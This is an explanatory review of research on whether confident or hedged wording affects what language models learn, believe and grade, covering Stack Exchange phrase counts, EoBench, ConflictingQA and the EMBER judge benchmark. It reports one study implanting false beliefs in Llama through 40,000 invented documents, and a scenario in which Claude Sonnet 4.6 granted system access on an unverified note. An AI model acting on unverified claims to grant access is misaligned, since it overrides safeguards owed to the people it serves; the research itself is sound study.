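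When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share was about 49% even in the 86-million-parameter model. With a different false rule, which made only one step of the solution wrong, the share was 56%, so consistency alone doesn't determine the result. The more usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single error, would have suggested a much stronger preference for the truth. The 86-million-parameter model passed that test 87% of the time with random errors, largely because it spread its remaining probability over a dozen possible errors, so each got little.

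A popular misconception resembles the consistent false rule, since many people state the same wrong thing. If they also state it firmly, learning to predict their text does little to make a model discount the claim or the wording. Wording could still help the model distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share features from which a model can infer a truthful "persona". As evidence, the paper reports that tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on topics outside that set. On this account, either firmness or careful hedging could mark a truthful writer, depending on who uses it in the training text.

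### Fifty markers before the answer

The 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues is still the usual starting point, although its newest model was GPT-4. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Jeopardy and Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, along with 53 questions about capital cities. They placed one of their fifty phrases after each question and let the model continue. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared within the next ten tokens.

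GPT-3's overall accuracy averaged 47% with weakeners and 40% with strengtheners, but it varied widely from phrase to phrase. On the capital cities, it was right only 14% of the time after "We realize it's…" and every time after many other phrases. On TriviaQA, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's…" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's…".

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with five more models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Davinci is the GPT-3 model from the main experiment, and ada, babbage and curie are smaller versions of it.

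| Type of phrase | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 9.1 | 25.7 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 58.9 | 79.3 |
| Hedges | 7.9 | 27.2 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 64.2 | 82.2 |
| Factive verbs | 7.8 | 23.7 | 29.3 | 34.7 | 55.5 | 77.1 |
| No factive verb | 8.5 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 46.8 | 64.1 | 82.1 |
| Evidence or source indicated | 8.7 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 44.9 | 64.0 | 82.0 |
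| No evidence or source indicated | 8.0 | 25.0 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 60.1 | 79.9 |

Hedges beat boosters in five of the six models, by between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points. In ada, boosters did slightly better, contrary to the original table's caption, which has hedges ahead in all six.

Factive verbs such as "realize" and "know" account for most of this gap. The full list of phrases contains 31 weakeners and 18 strengtheners, and 11 of the strengtheners are factive. If the rows for hedges and boosters cover all of these phrases, as seems likely from the numbers, the seven non-factive strengtheners averaged about 46% with davinci, compared with 47% for the hedges, and about 83% with GPT-4, compared with 82%. Phrases that assert certainty without presupposing that the answer is true therefore did about as well as hedges.

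The experiment can't isolate the effect of a bare "definitely", because even this comparison mixes confident wording with references to evidence. Three of the seven phrases, such as "According to the latest research it's…", point to evidence, and indicating evidence mostly helped. Eight of the 31 weakeners also name a source, including "Wikipedia says it's…", which most readers would take as support for a claim.

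Adding any phrase usually made GPT-3's answers less accurate. On TriviaQA, it got 62.5% of the questions right without a phrase, and only "Online says it's…" did better, at 66%. On Jeopardy, none of the phrases beat the 45% it got without one, and even just "It's…" lowered accuracy to 38%. On Natural Questions, however, seven phrases improved accuracy, and six of those expressed uncertainty. So strengtheners and weakeners differ mostly in how much they lower accuracy.

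Rarity is an unlikely explanation for why some phrases lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this by measuring each phrase's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the words low probability, and found almost no correlation with accuracy on TriviaQA (−0.03). But a phrase can be common and still rarely come before the answer to a question. "We realize it's…" may be an example, since in ordinary prose it is probably followed by words like "been a long wait" more often than by the name of a city.

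When the model answered correctly, it was slightly less confident in the correct answer after weakeners than after strengtheners on three of the four question sets (on TriviaQA, for example, it gave that answer a probability of 53% against 55%). The comparison may be uneven because the model answered more questions correctly after weakeners, and those may have included harder ones.

The model also spread probability slightly more evenly over its other candidate answers after weakeners. Zhou and colleagues measured this with entropy, which rises as the spread becomes more even. On the capital cities, entropy was 3.08 after weakeners and 2.88 after strengtheners, and on the other sets the difference was below 0.1. One might expect this effect from words that express uncertainty, but the model was also right more often after them.

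A smaller experiment suggests that examples can change what the model does with these phrases. The researchers gave GPT-3 fifty worked examples in which a strengthener appeared only when the model had put more than half of its probability on the correct answer, or a weakener only when it had put less than half there. They then tested it on 100 new questions. When the phrase came before the answer, accuracy was 67% with strengtheners and 59% with weakeners, whereas it had originally been higher with weakeners. With so few questions, the difference could be chance. Weakeners were also more informative than strengtheners when the model added them itself. Its answers were right 74% of the time with a weakener and 83% without one, compared with 80% with a strengthener and 79% without one.

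### Who writes "I'm sure" on Stack Exchange

To find out why certainty seemed to hurt, Zhou and colleagues counted twelve phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites. The table shows how often the phrases occur per million words.

| Phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
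| "I'm sure" or "I am sure" | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| "I'm certain" or "I am certain" | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **All certainty phrases** | **279.6** | **103.7** |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "It should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "It could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "It might be" | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| "Maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **All uncertainty phrases** | **222.3** | **436.2** |

Certainty phrases are about 2.7 times as common in questions as in answers, and uncertainty phrases are about twice as common in answers as in questions. These phrases can therefore help a model predict whether a post is a question or an answer. By raw count, 78% of certainty phrases are in questions and 59% of uncertainty phrases are in answers. People who ask questions don't usually answer them, so a good text predictor should assign a lower probability to an answer coming next after a certainty phrase. This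 could lower accuracy on trivia questions even if the model hasn't learned to associate confidence with unreliability.

But the result for certainty depends entirely on "I know". The other certainty phrases are about equally common in questions (34.4 per million words) and answers (34.7). People often use "I know" for something other than confidence in an answer, as in "I know how to sort a list, but…". It also wasn't one of the fifty phrases in the experiment, where the closest was "We know it's…".

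The result for hedges is more robust. Even without "I think", the uncertainty phrases are about 2.2 times as common in answers as in questions. A model could therefore have learned that hedges tend to introduce answers while most certainty phrases are neutral, which would still give weakeners higher accuracy. "It must be" provides a small further check because it is a strengthener that appears more often in answers. On Jeopardy it gave the best accuracy of any phrase in the experiment (39%), although it wasn't among the best on TriviaQA.

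Writers in these posts often use such phrases for purposes other than expressing confidence. In a sample of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, 34 served to admit ignorance or establish that the writer belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Another 22 helped narrow down the problem. In a similar sample of "I think" from answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think this should work for you", which someone may write even when quite sure of the solution.

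Zhou and colleagues put figures from 0% to 100% into phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's…", and GPT-3's accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90%. In 21 of 28 comparisons, it gave the correct answer a lower probability when the phrase used 100% than when it used 90%. They then read 100 uses of "100%" in Stack Exchange posts, leaving out computer code. Forty-four were negated, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 expressed complete certainty. A model trained on such text could learn to associate "100%" with doubt.

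### What the counts leave open

The Stack Exchange counts don't give a likelihood ratio for confident wording, because they compare questions with answers, and nobody checked whether the statements in either were true. Answers containing "it must be" could be right more or less often than answers containing "maybe", and the counts would be the same. In the laboratory, people's confidence was weakly related to their accuracy, so the confident statements they write may well be true slightly more often than the hesitant ones.

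Searches for confidence markers also miss plain statements, which have none. This is a serious gap, since people accept plain claims about as readily as firm ones, and a good deal of factual writing has no markers. An encyclopedia gives a city's population without adding "I'm sure". If plain statements in training text are mostly reliable, a model could learn to treat any marker as a sign that a statement is less reliable, which would fit the finding that most phrases lowered accuracy.

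The explanation is also correlational. Zhou and colleagues found a pattern in a collection of text and a matching pattern in models, but they didn't test whether removing it from the text would remove it from the models. The Pile is not the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Politeness and admissions of ignorance may also be much more common on a technical help site than in medical guidelines or news reports. The models are old, and the gap between hedges and boosters shrank from 7.6 points with davinci to 2.9 with GPT-4, so current models may not show it.

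Researchers can also try to trace a model's behavior back to particular documents. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked models questions and then had them give the probability that each answer was correct. For each response, they found ten training examples with words similar to the question and answer, and ten with words similar to the request for a probability. They then estimated which examples had more influence by checking whether training on each one would push the model in the same direction as training on the model's own response.

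In about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B and about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B, examples that resembled the question and answer had more influence than examples that merely mentioned confidence. The larger model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on the second kind of text. However, summarizing the same scores another way gave the opposite result for OLMo2-13B, and Xia and colleagues warn that individual influence estimates are noisy. The result also concerns how a model learns to state its own confidence, so we can't infer from it how the model would treat someone else's.

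### Experiments that change the text

Experiments give stronger evidence when researchers control which signals accompany reliable text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags to show that a model can learn such a link. Their further tests showed that the link closely follows the data. When each tag accompanied correct statements half of the time, the model treated the two tags alike.

When the tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one, even though the training data included questions and answers that contradicted the false statements. A model can therefore learn a mistake because it comes with a usually reliable cue, much as listeners may miss a trustworthy speaker's occasional error.

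The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other model families, including Llama 2. A weak version appeared even in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so the effect doesn't depend on prior learning about trustworthy language.

In one variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage of training and replaced the tags with "is" and "is not", whose meanings the model had already learned. When asked directly whom a made-up name stood for, the model did better with names from the "is" statements. It did no better with them on questions about the person's life, such as where they had lived. Even a flat denial, which is much stronger than a hedge, therefore made a difference on only one kind of question.

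Their leading explanation is that the first stage of training changes how the model learns afterwards. Once the model has seen that statements with the good tag help to answer questions, a training step on a new statement with that tag also moves it toward the right answers to related questions. They measured the directions of training steps and found that steps on statements agreed better with steps on the related questions when the statements had the good tag. They also looked for a trace of the name's tag in the model's internal activity as it answered a question, and found none in the standard setup. The tag therefore seems to have had its effect when the model learned the statement, and the model probably wasn't recalling a source and deciding whether to trust it when it answered. If "definitely" works in the same way, a model could have learned more from firm documents without giving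 extra weight to a firm claim in a prompt.

Names of sources can work like tags. *Taken out of context* (2023) uses 60 fictional chatbots and two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagree about every chatbot. The training text also described 40 of the chatbots without naming a source, and each of these descriptions agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this text and asked it about the remaining 20 chatbots. The table shows how often it gave TechNews's version.

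| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model sided with it 92% of the time. Always siding with the more reliable outlet would produce the most correct answers, so this result doesn't establish that the model overrated TechNews. Testing that would require the probabilities behind its answers. The result does show how a moderate difference in reliability can lead to a nearly complete preference when a model has to give a single answer. The task also only required the model to repeat a description. When the researchers asked it to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, their early results were inconclusive.

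*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that language models favor some sources over others when facts in a prompt conflict. They presumably learned this from ordinary text. But an outlet's name is a more consistent signal of reliability than the word "definitely", which reliable and unreliable people both use.

Developers can make markers more informative by writing the training text themselves. The synthetic text in *It's All Training* includes questions that are absurd, ambiguous or based on a false premise, and the target response to 20% of all questions is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers included these because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always answer.

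In the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, Wikipedia supported 50% of the stated facts when confident symbols dominated the model's reasoning and 41% when uncertain ones did. The 56-million-parameter model's symbols didn't predict accuracy, but it still stated slightly fewer facts per topic when uncertain symbols dominated (10.6 against 11.7). These results concern only the models' own claims, not how they treat other people's.

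A direct test would train matched models on firm, plain and hedged versions of the same facts, then compare what they learned. No known work from 2025 or 2026 reports such a comparison. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It describes training Llama 3.3 70B to treat false claims as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, using 40,000 invented documents for each claim. This worked well for most claims. The model used the false temperature when writing recipes and code for a smart oven, and its replies often defended the claim against another model's objections.

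Their invented text could be very firm. One sample conversation calls the baking temperature a "fundamental, non-negotiable technical standard". With no hedged version to compare, we can't tell whether the firmness helped. Disclaimers warning that the documents were false reduced the model's belief only in the most blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. A disclaimer is a much clearer warning than "maybe", so a hedge in a training document may have even less effect on belief in plausible claims, at least when thousands of other documents repeat the same claim.

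## Whether firm wording makes models accept false claims

A model can favor firm claims only if it can tell firm wording from hedged wording, and most models can. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was, from 0 to 100. The sentences used 14 expressions, such as "almost certain" and "very unlikely", and concerned strangers' lives, so nobody could know whether they were true.

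Eight of the ten models gave higher numbers to the expressions that people treat as stronger. Seven of them matched the most common human answers better than individual people did on average. GPT-4's average for each expression was typically within 5 points of the human average. OLMo 7B, one of the two models that did not rank the expressions as people do, was off by 21 points.

Newer models do this too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability words presented without any speaker or statement. The models' averages followed the same order as people's but were mostly somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People disagree about that word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50.

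Some small models, however, use words like "definitely" inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 ended up 4.5 points from the original number and Llama 3 8B 27.7 points, which is worse than the error of about 25 it would get by answering 50 every time. A small model that ignores "definitely" may therefore have no stable interpretation of such words.

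A model's factual knowledge also affects its estimate of how confident a speaker is. When Belem and colleagues used trivia statements, the six models that best matched people rated speakers' confidence 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones with the same wording. People showed a much smaller difference. A model that can correctly name Paris as the capital of France may therefore rate someone who says it is London as less sure than their words suggest. This matters because most experiments on persuading models use false claims.

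### An early test of "definitely"

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences like "Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz" with the same sentences without "definitely". It tested six Pythia base models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on questions about 122 topics. These models were trained only on the Pile, the text collection in which Zhou and colleagues counted certainty phrases, so any effect of "definitely" must have come from that text.

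The researchers measured how much a sentence *c* changed the model's probabilities for each possible answer *a* to a question *q*:

$$\text{persuasion score}=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

The score is zero if the sentence changes nothing. Adding "definitely" tended to raise the score for yes-no questions, especially in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but not for open questions such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?"

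This is weak evidence that firmer wording made the models more likely to accept the claim, because the score counts any change in their answers, whether toward the claim or away from it. After the sentence about Oz, a model that accepts the claim should answer "no" to "Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?" If "definitely" merely makes "yes" more likely, the score can rise while the model's answer moves away from the claim. Du and colleagues suspect that the models associate "definitely" with "yes". Such an association would be a case of imitation and would explain why the effect didn't extend to open questions.

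### One false claim, step by step

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* avoids much of this problem by asking about each claim in both directions. Its full benchmark, EoBench, has 19 types of wording in four groups. The first group varies the form of the claim, including plain statements, commands, rhetorical questions and several kinds of "if" sentence. The second varies the evidence, such as an authority, hearsay or somebody's belief. The third expresses strong or weak certainty, and the fourth varies tone, from formal to sarcastic.

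The researchers started from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 facts from the Wikidata database. They kept facts with only one right answer, sampled about 3,460 of them across 15 topics such as capitals and authors, and replaced each right answer with a wrong one of the same kind. They then worded each false claim in 19 ways, which produced about 66,000 items. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, six each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

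One item might be "The capital of France is definitely London." The researchers first check that the model gets the fact right without the claim in the prompt. They ask whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is, and keep the item for that model only if it answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. They then put the claim before each question and ask both again.

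| Is Paris the capital of France? | Is London the capital of France? | How the answers count |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Follows the claim |
| Yes | No | Keeps prior knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | No | Neither |

The context-following rate leaves out the pairs that count as neither:

$$\text{context-following rate}=\frac{N_{\text{claim}}}{N_{\text{claim}}+N_{\text{prior}}}$$

A model that says "yes" to everything after "definitely" therefore doesn't count as persuaded. But the rate can still mislead. Suppose that with plain wording, the model follows the claim in 40 of 100 pairs, keeps its prior knowledge in 40 and does neither in 20, for a rate of 40/80, or 50%. If "definitely" makes it answer "yes" twice in 20 of the pairs where it had kept its prior knowledge, the rate rises to 40/60, or 67%, although the model hasn't accepted any more claims. Ruling this out requires knowing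 how many pairs of each wording fell into the last two rows.

### Which wordings persuade

The researchers averaged each wording type's rank across models and compared it with the average ranks they got by shuffling the types at random. A type that made no difference would tend to rank around tenth out of 19. The study has two versions, both from July 2026. The table shows results from the revised one, which leaves out two models that knew fewer than 10% of the facts.

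| Rank compared with chance | Types of wording |
|---|---|
| Higher | Commands ("Remember that…"), appeals to authority, emotional appeals, formal language, language for children, suppositions ("Suppose…") |
| No reliable difference | Strong certainty ("definitely"), plain statements, hearsay ("I've heard that…"), presuppositions, "if… then" statements, informal language, poetic language, social media style, sarcasm |
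| Lower | Weak certainty ("might be"), reports of someone's belief, counterfactuals, rhetorical questions |

The results in the conference proceedings version list only commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority as ranking higher than chance, and only weak certainty as ranking lower. Strong certainty doesn't differ reliably from chance in either version.

People responded similarly to the AI agent Marvin, relying on it much less when it hedged but little or no more when it said "I'm certain" than when it answered plainly. However, the ranking test doesn't compare "definitely" directly with the plain statement, so strong wording could be slightly more persuasive than plain wording in most models while both rank near the middle of the list. Most of the Qwen3 models also followed false claims in nearly any wording, so firmer wording could hardly make them accept more.

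The strong category also mixes phrases that can differ in how sure they sound. Each type in the revised version has ten templates, and those for strong certainty include both "definitely" and "must be". People often use "must be" for a conclusion they haven't checked, as in "she must be home by now", so it can sound less sure than a plain statement. If "definitely" made models more likely to follow a claim and "must be" made them less likely, the average would hide both effects.

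### Larger models and the Qwen3 exception

Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally followed false claims less often than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that models with more parameters store more knowledge, which makes their prior answers harder to override. The tuned Qwen3 models didn't follow this trend. Their rates stayed high at every size, although the revised results show an exception for the group of wordings that cite evidence. Llama 3 models followed false claims less often than Qwen3 models of similar size. The researchers don't know why, but they point to training data as a likely cause. Base models mostly followed false claims more often than tuned ones.

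The filter for prior knowledge makes model sizes harder to compare, because each model answers questions about a different set of facts. Small models' sets probably contain mostly well-known facts, while large models' sets also include obscure ones. Du and colleagues found that a Pythia model's answers were somewhat easier to change when the training text rarely mentioned the right answer near the subject of the question. Answers about the obscure facts should therefore be easier to change, so the effect of size may be greater than the rates suggest.

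In Gemma 3 and the tuned Qwen3 models, the differences between the four groups of wording tended to grow with model size, even though larger Gemma 3 models followed fewer false claims overall.

### What a false claim can't reveal

These models may still be sensitive to confidence even though "definitely" had no effect. They had already given the right answers, and by Bayes' rule even a sensible listener who knew the right answer would shift only slightly toward London. A model that shifted this little would still answer both questions from prior knowledge, so its context-following rate wouldn't change.

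Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, introduce a score for how far a prompt moves a model's whole range of answers toward a chosen target. Unlike the earlier persuasion score, it takes direction into account. Applying it to firm, plain and hedged versions of the same claim could show whether "definitely" has a small effect that yes-no answers miss. Testing claims the model is undecided about would also leave more room for wording to matter.

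EoBench also can't show whether a model with a low score is detecting false claims or resisting new claims in general, because every claim in the benchmark is false. To find out, researchers would need to add true claims that the model doesn't already know and see whether it accepts them more readily than the false ones.

Weak wording may have its effect only because models understand what a sentence asserts, not because they trust the speaker less. Someone who says "the capital of France might be London" hasn't said that it is, so a model can fully believe the speaker and still answer that the capital is Paris. The same goes for "my brother believes", and a counterfactual doesn't even suggest that London is the real capital.

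The context-following rate doesn't distinguish between a model that is convinced by a false claim and one that is playing along, which is a problem for commands and suppositions. "Suppose London is the capital of France" gives no reason to think the claim is true, but it ranked above chance in the revised results. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether London is the capital may be going along with the supposition, as a person would in a game. "Remember that London is the capital of France" can likewise work as an instruction about how to answer.

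Testing whether a model acts on a claim comes somewhat closer to measuring acceptance. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had models decide whether to give a fictional employee access to a system, based on a stored note that overstated her clearance. The models acted on the note when it was a plain statement and mostly discounted it when it contained a word such as "probably". But most of them responded to "reportedly" almost as they did to a plain statement. The effects of other hearsay phrases varied by model.

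Unlike the capital of France, the employee's clearance was a fact the models could learn only from the note, so it was reasonable for them to use a plain note. Kwon's scenarios were small and artificial, and none tested a strengthener. Still, the results suggest that hedging can affect a model's decisions as well as its answers to quiz questions. They also fit the EoBench result that hearsay wasn't reliably less persuasive than other wordings.

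### When models deny what a user believes

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) used similar phrases but tested whether models recognize what a user claims to believe. They gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 18 expressions in place of "believe" and 500 true and 500 false claims. The right answer is always "yes", whether or not X is true.

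With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. This gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember", so it doesn't simply grow with the user's certainty. "Remember" may be a special case because, like "know", it usually implies that what follows is true. With "seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when X was false.

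In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when the user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident. At "100% confident", it fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, because the models more often told users that they weren't certain of the false claim. Accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

These mistakes are nearly the opposite of believing a confident speaker, because the models correctly identified X as false but answered whether X was true instead of the question they were asked. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, Nguyen and Salim found that 43% was mainly about checking whether X was true. On false claims, the models were right 25% of the time when they did this and 76% of the time otherwise. For four expressions, including "believe" and "am certain", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to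 81%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37%.

The drop at 100% may occur because extreme certainty makes models check facts more. People did the reverse in the weight-guessing experiment, buying less feedback about the confident adviser. But the study of models doesn't report how often they checked facts at each level of confidence, so this explanation is a guess.

### Assertiveness inside a model

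Researchers can also look for confident wording in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to predict people's assertiveness ratings of 645 texts, such as news comments and persuasive arguments. The model's activations for the 25 most assertive texts differed most from those for the rest in the fifth and sixth of its 16 layers.

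Those 25 texts formed two groups. Using summaries written by ChatGPT, the researchers labeled one group emotional and the other, whose texts relied on facts and statistics, logical. They then removed each group's typical activation pattern. Removing the emotional pattern made the model predict assertiveness less accurately for many kinds of text, while removing the logical pattern mainly affected predictions for the logical texts. Expressions of certainty overlapped only partly with the logical group and had little influence on the predictions.

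Twenty-five texts are very few to divide into two groups. The researchers had also trained the model to rate assertiveness, and that training may have created or strengthened these patterns. Even if ordinary models have the same patterns, this wouldn't show that they use assertiveness to judge truth. A model that predicts text needs to represent tone for other reasons, such as continuing an angry letter in the same style.

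In Kwon's experiment, when the note said that the employee was "reportedly" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually pointed out in its reasoning that nobody had verified this, but gave her access anyway.

To test whether a model uses assertiveness to judge truth, researchers would have to change the internal pattern while the model decides whether a claim is true. If the model relies on the pattern, removing it should make the model's responses to firm and hedged versions of the claim more similar. Tsujimura and Tagade measured only how well the model predicted assertiveness ratings.

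Nguyen and Salim used this kind of intervention to study their own question. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on particular words in the prompt when answering. In all ten models, attention to false claims was higher on the questions the model got wrong, although the difference was negligible in one. When they reduced this attention, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at confirming users' beliefs rose from 74% to 82%, while its ability to judge whether the claims were true barely changed. None of the other nine models clearly improved.

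## How models compare confident and hedged texts

A model can check a false claim about the capital of France against what it already knows. A model that answers from web pages or grades other models' answers has to compare texts, often without knowing which is right, so wording could matter more. So far, a confident style hasn't made models favor a web page, but graders have marked answers down considerably for hedging, sometimes even when they were given the correct answer.

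### Web pages that disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built a dataset called ConflictingQA from real web pages that give opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Google searches supplied the pages. Two models labeled each page yes or no, and the researchers dropped any page on which the labels differed. They then cut each page to its most relevant passage, usually a few hundred words long.

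In each contest, a model read one yes passage and one no passage and answered the question using only those two. A passage's win rate is the share of its contests in which the model gave that passage's answer:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{contests in which the model's answer matches the passage}}{\text{all contests between the passage and its opponents}}$$

The model compared each passage with at least five others, in both orders, because the order can affect its choice. Five others make ten comparisons, so if the model chooses the passage in seven of them, the passage's win rate is 70%.

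To test the effect of style, the researchers had Claude Instant rewrite the yes passages to sound extremely confident without changing their content. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the original passages. Stylistic changes, including the confident rewrite, had a neutral or negative effect on win rates compared with the control. But adding an opening line that identified the question the text was about raised win rates substantially.

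The rewriting may also have made the passages slightly less relevant. The longest run of words a passage shared with the question averaged 2.41 words when the researchers only added contact details at the end, and 2.17 after the confident rewrite. The models favored passages that resembled the question, so part of any loss could come from the reduced overlap rather than the tone.

Wan and colleagues tested confident rewrites but not hedged ones. People accept firm and plain claims about equally often, so a neutral result for the confident rewrites doesn't show that models differ from people. However, web articles on contentious questions usually contain some hedges, which a confident rewrite presumably removes. If the models had discounted hedged passages as heavily as people discounted Marvin's hedged answers, the confident rewrites should have been more convincing than the originals.

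The five models date from 2023, and no one seems to have repeated the confident rewrite with newer ones. The closest recent work, *Whose Facts Win?*, puts conflicting facts about invented people and places in tables to keep writing style from affecting the result. Most of its 13 models chose facts from a government source over facts from a newspaper, and chose either over facts from individuals. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, the models chose the user's facts over the government's. When two users' names appeared above a single table, the models still chose the government's facts, so the change came mainly from the repeated text and not from the number of people who agreed.

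### Adding hedges to answers

Researchers and developers often use language models as judges to grade or compare answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, EMBER, to test whether epistemic markers affect the grades.

The first part of EMBER uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to trivia and search questions. People had marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then produced a strengthened and a hedged version of each answer, with instructions to add a marker and change nothing else. The markers came from lists of the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that language models use most, and the more common ones appeared more often. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and labeled the answer correct or incorrect.

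The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthened | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
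| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Every judge accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, when they contained a hedge. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored answers with markers, but their main table appears to swap its results for right and wrong answers. The figures above combine their separate results for the two question sets and show GPT-4 Turbo following the general pattern.

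The penalty for hedging varies a lot. Llama 3 8B rejected about half of the right answers once they contained a hedge, while Llama 3 70B rejected only 3 percentage points more than it did without the hedge. Larger models generally did better, but GPT-4o lost 19 points. On the Bing chatbot's right answers, GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points, so the penalty also depends on the rest of the answer.

The second part of EMBER gives the judge an instruction and two responses, one right and one wrong, with no reference answer. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to pick the right response. Here is how often each judge succeeded when at most one response had a marker.

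| Judge | Both plain | Right one hedged | Right one strengthened | Wrong one strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

Every judge did worse when the right response was hedged, and Llama 3 8B fell slightly below chance. GPT-4o lost only 5 points, compared with the 19 it lost when judging GPT-4's answers with a reference. One likely reason is that it had to pick one of two responses here, so rejecting the hedged response meant choosing an incorrect one.

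Strengtheners also counted against a response. When they were added to the wrong response, the judges became more accurate, whereas the confidence heuristic predicts that they would be misled more often. Some of the penalty may be for clumsy English, as in one right response that reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

Hedges can also change which model looks better. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's plain responses beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, this fell to 22.8%. Both responses in a pair could be right or both wrong, so the judge often couldn't choose between them on correctness alone. It might be fair to prefer the plainer of two right answers, so not all of the drop necessarily counts as bias. Still, ranking models this way discourages expressions of doubt, and reward models, which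 also score answers, could do the same during training.

### What the human graders show

Lee and colleagues also had nine people grade a sample of 100 trivia answers against the reference answers. Three people graded the plain answers, three graded the strengthened versions and three graded the hedged versions. Their grades were correct 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively, a difference of one verdict out of the 300 for each version. By comparison, GPT-4o graded about 91% of GPT-4's plain answers correctly but only 76% of the hedged ones, counting right and wrong answers together.

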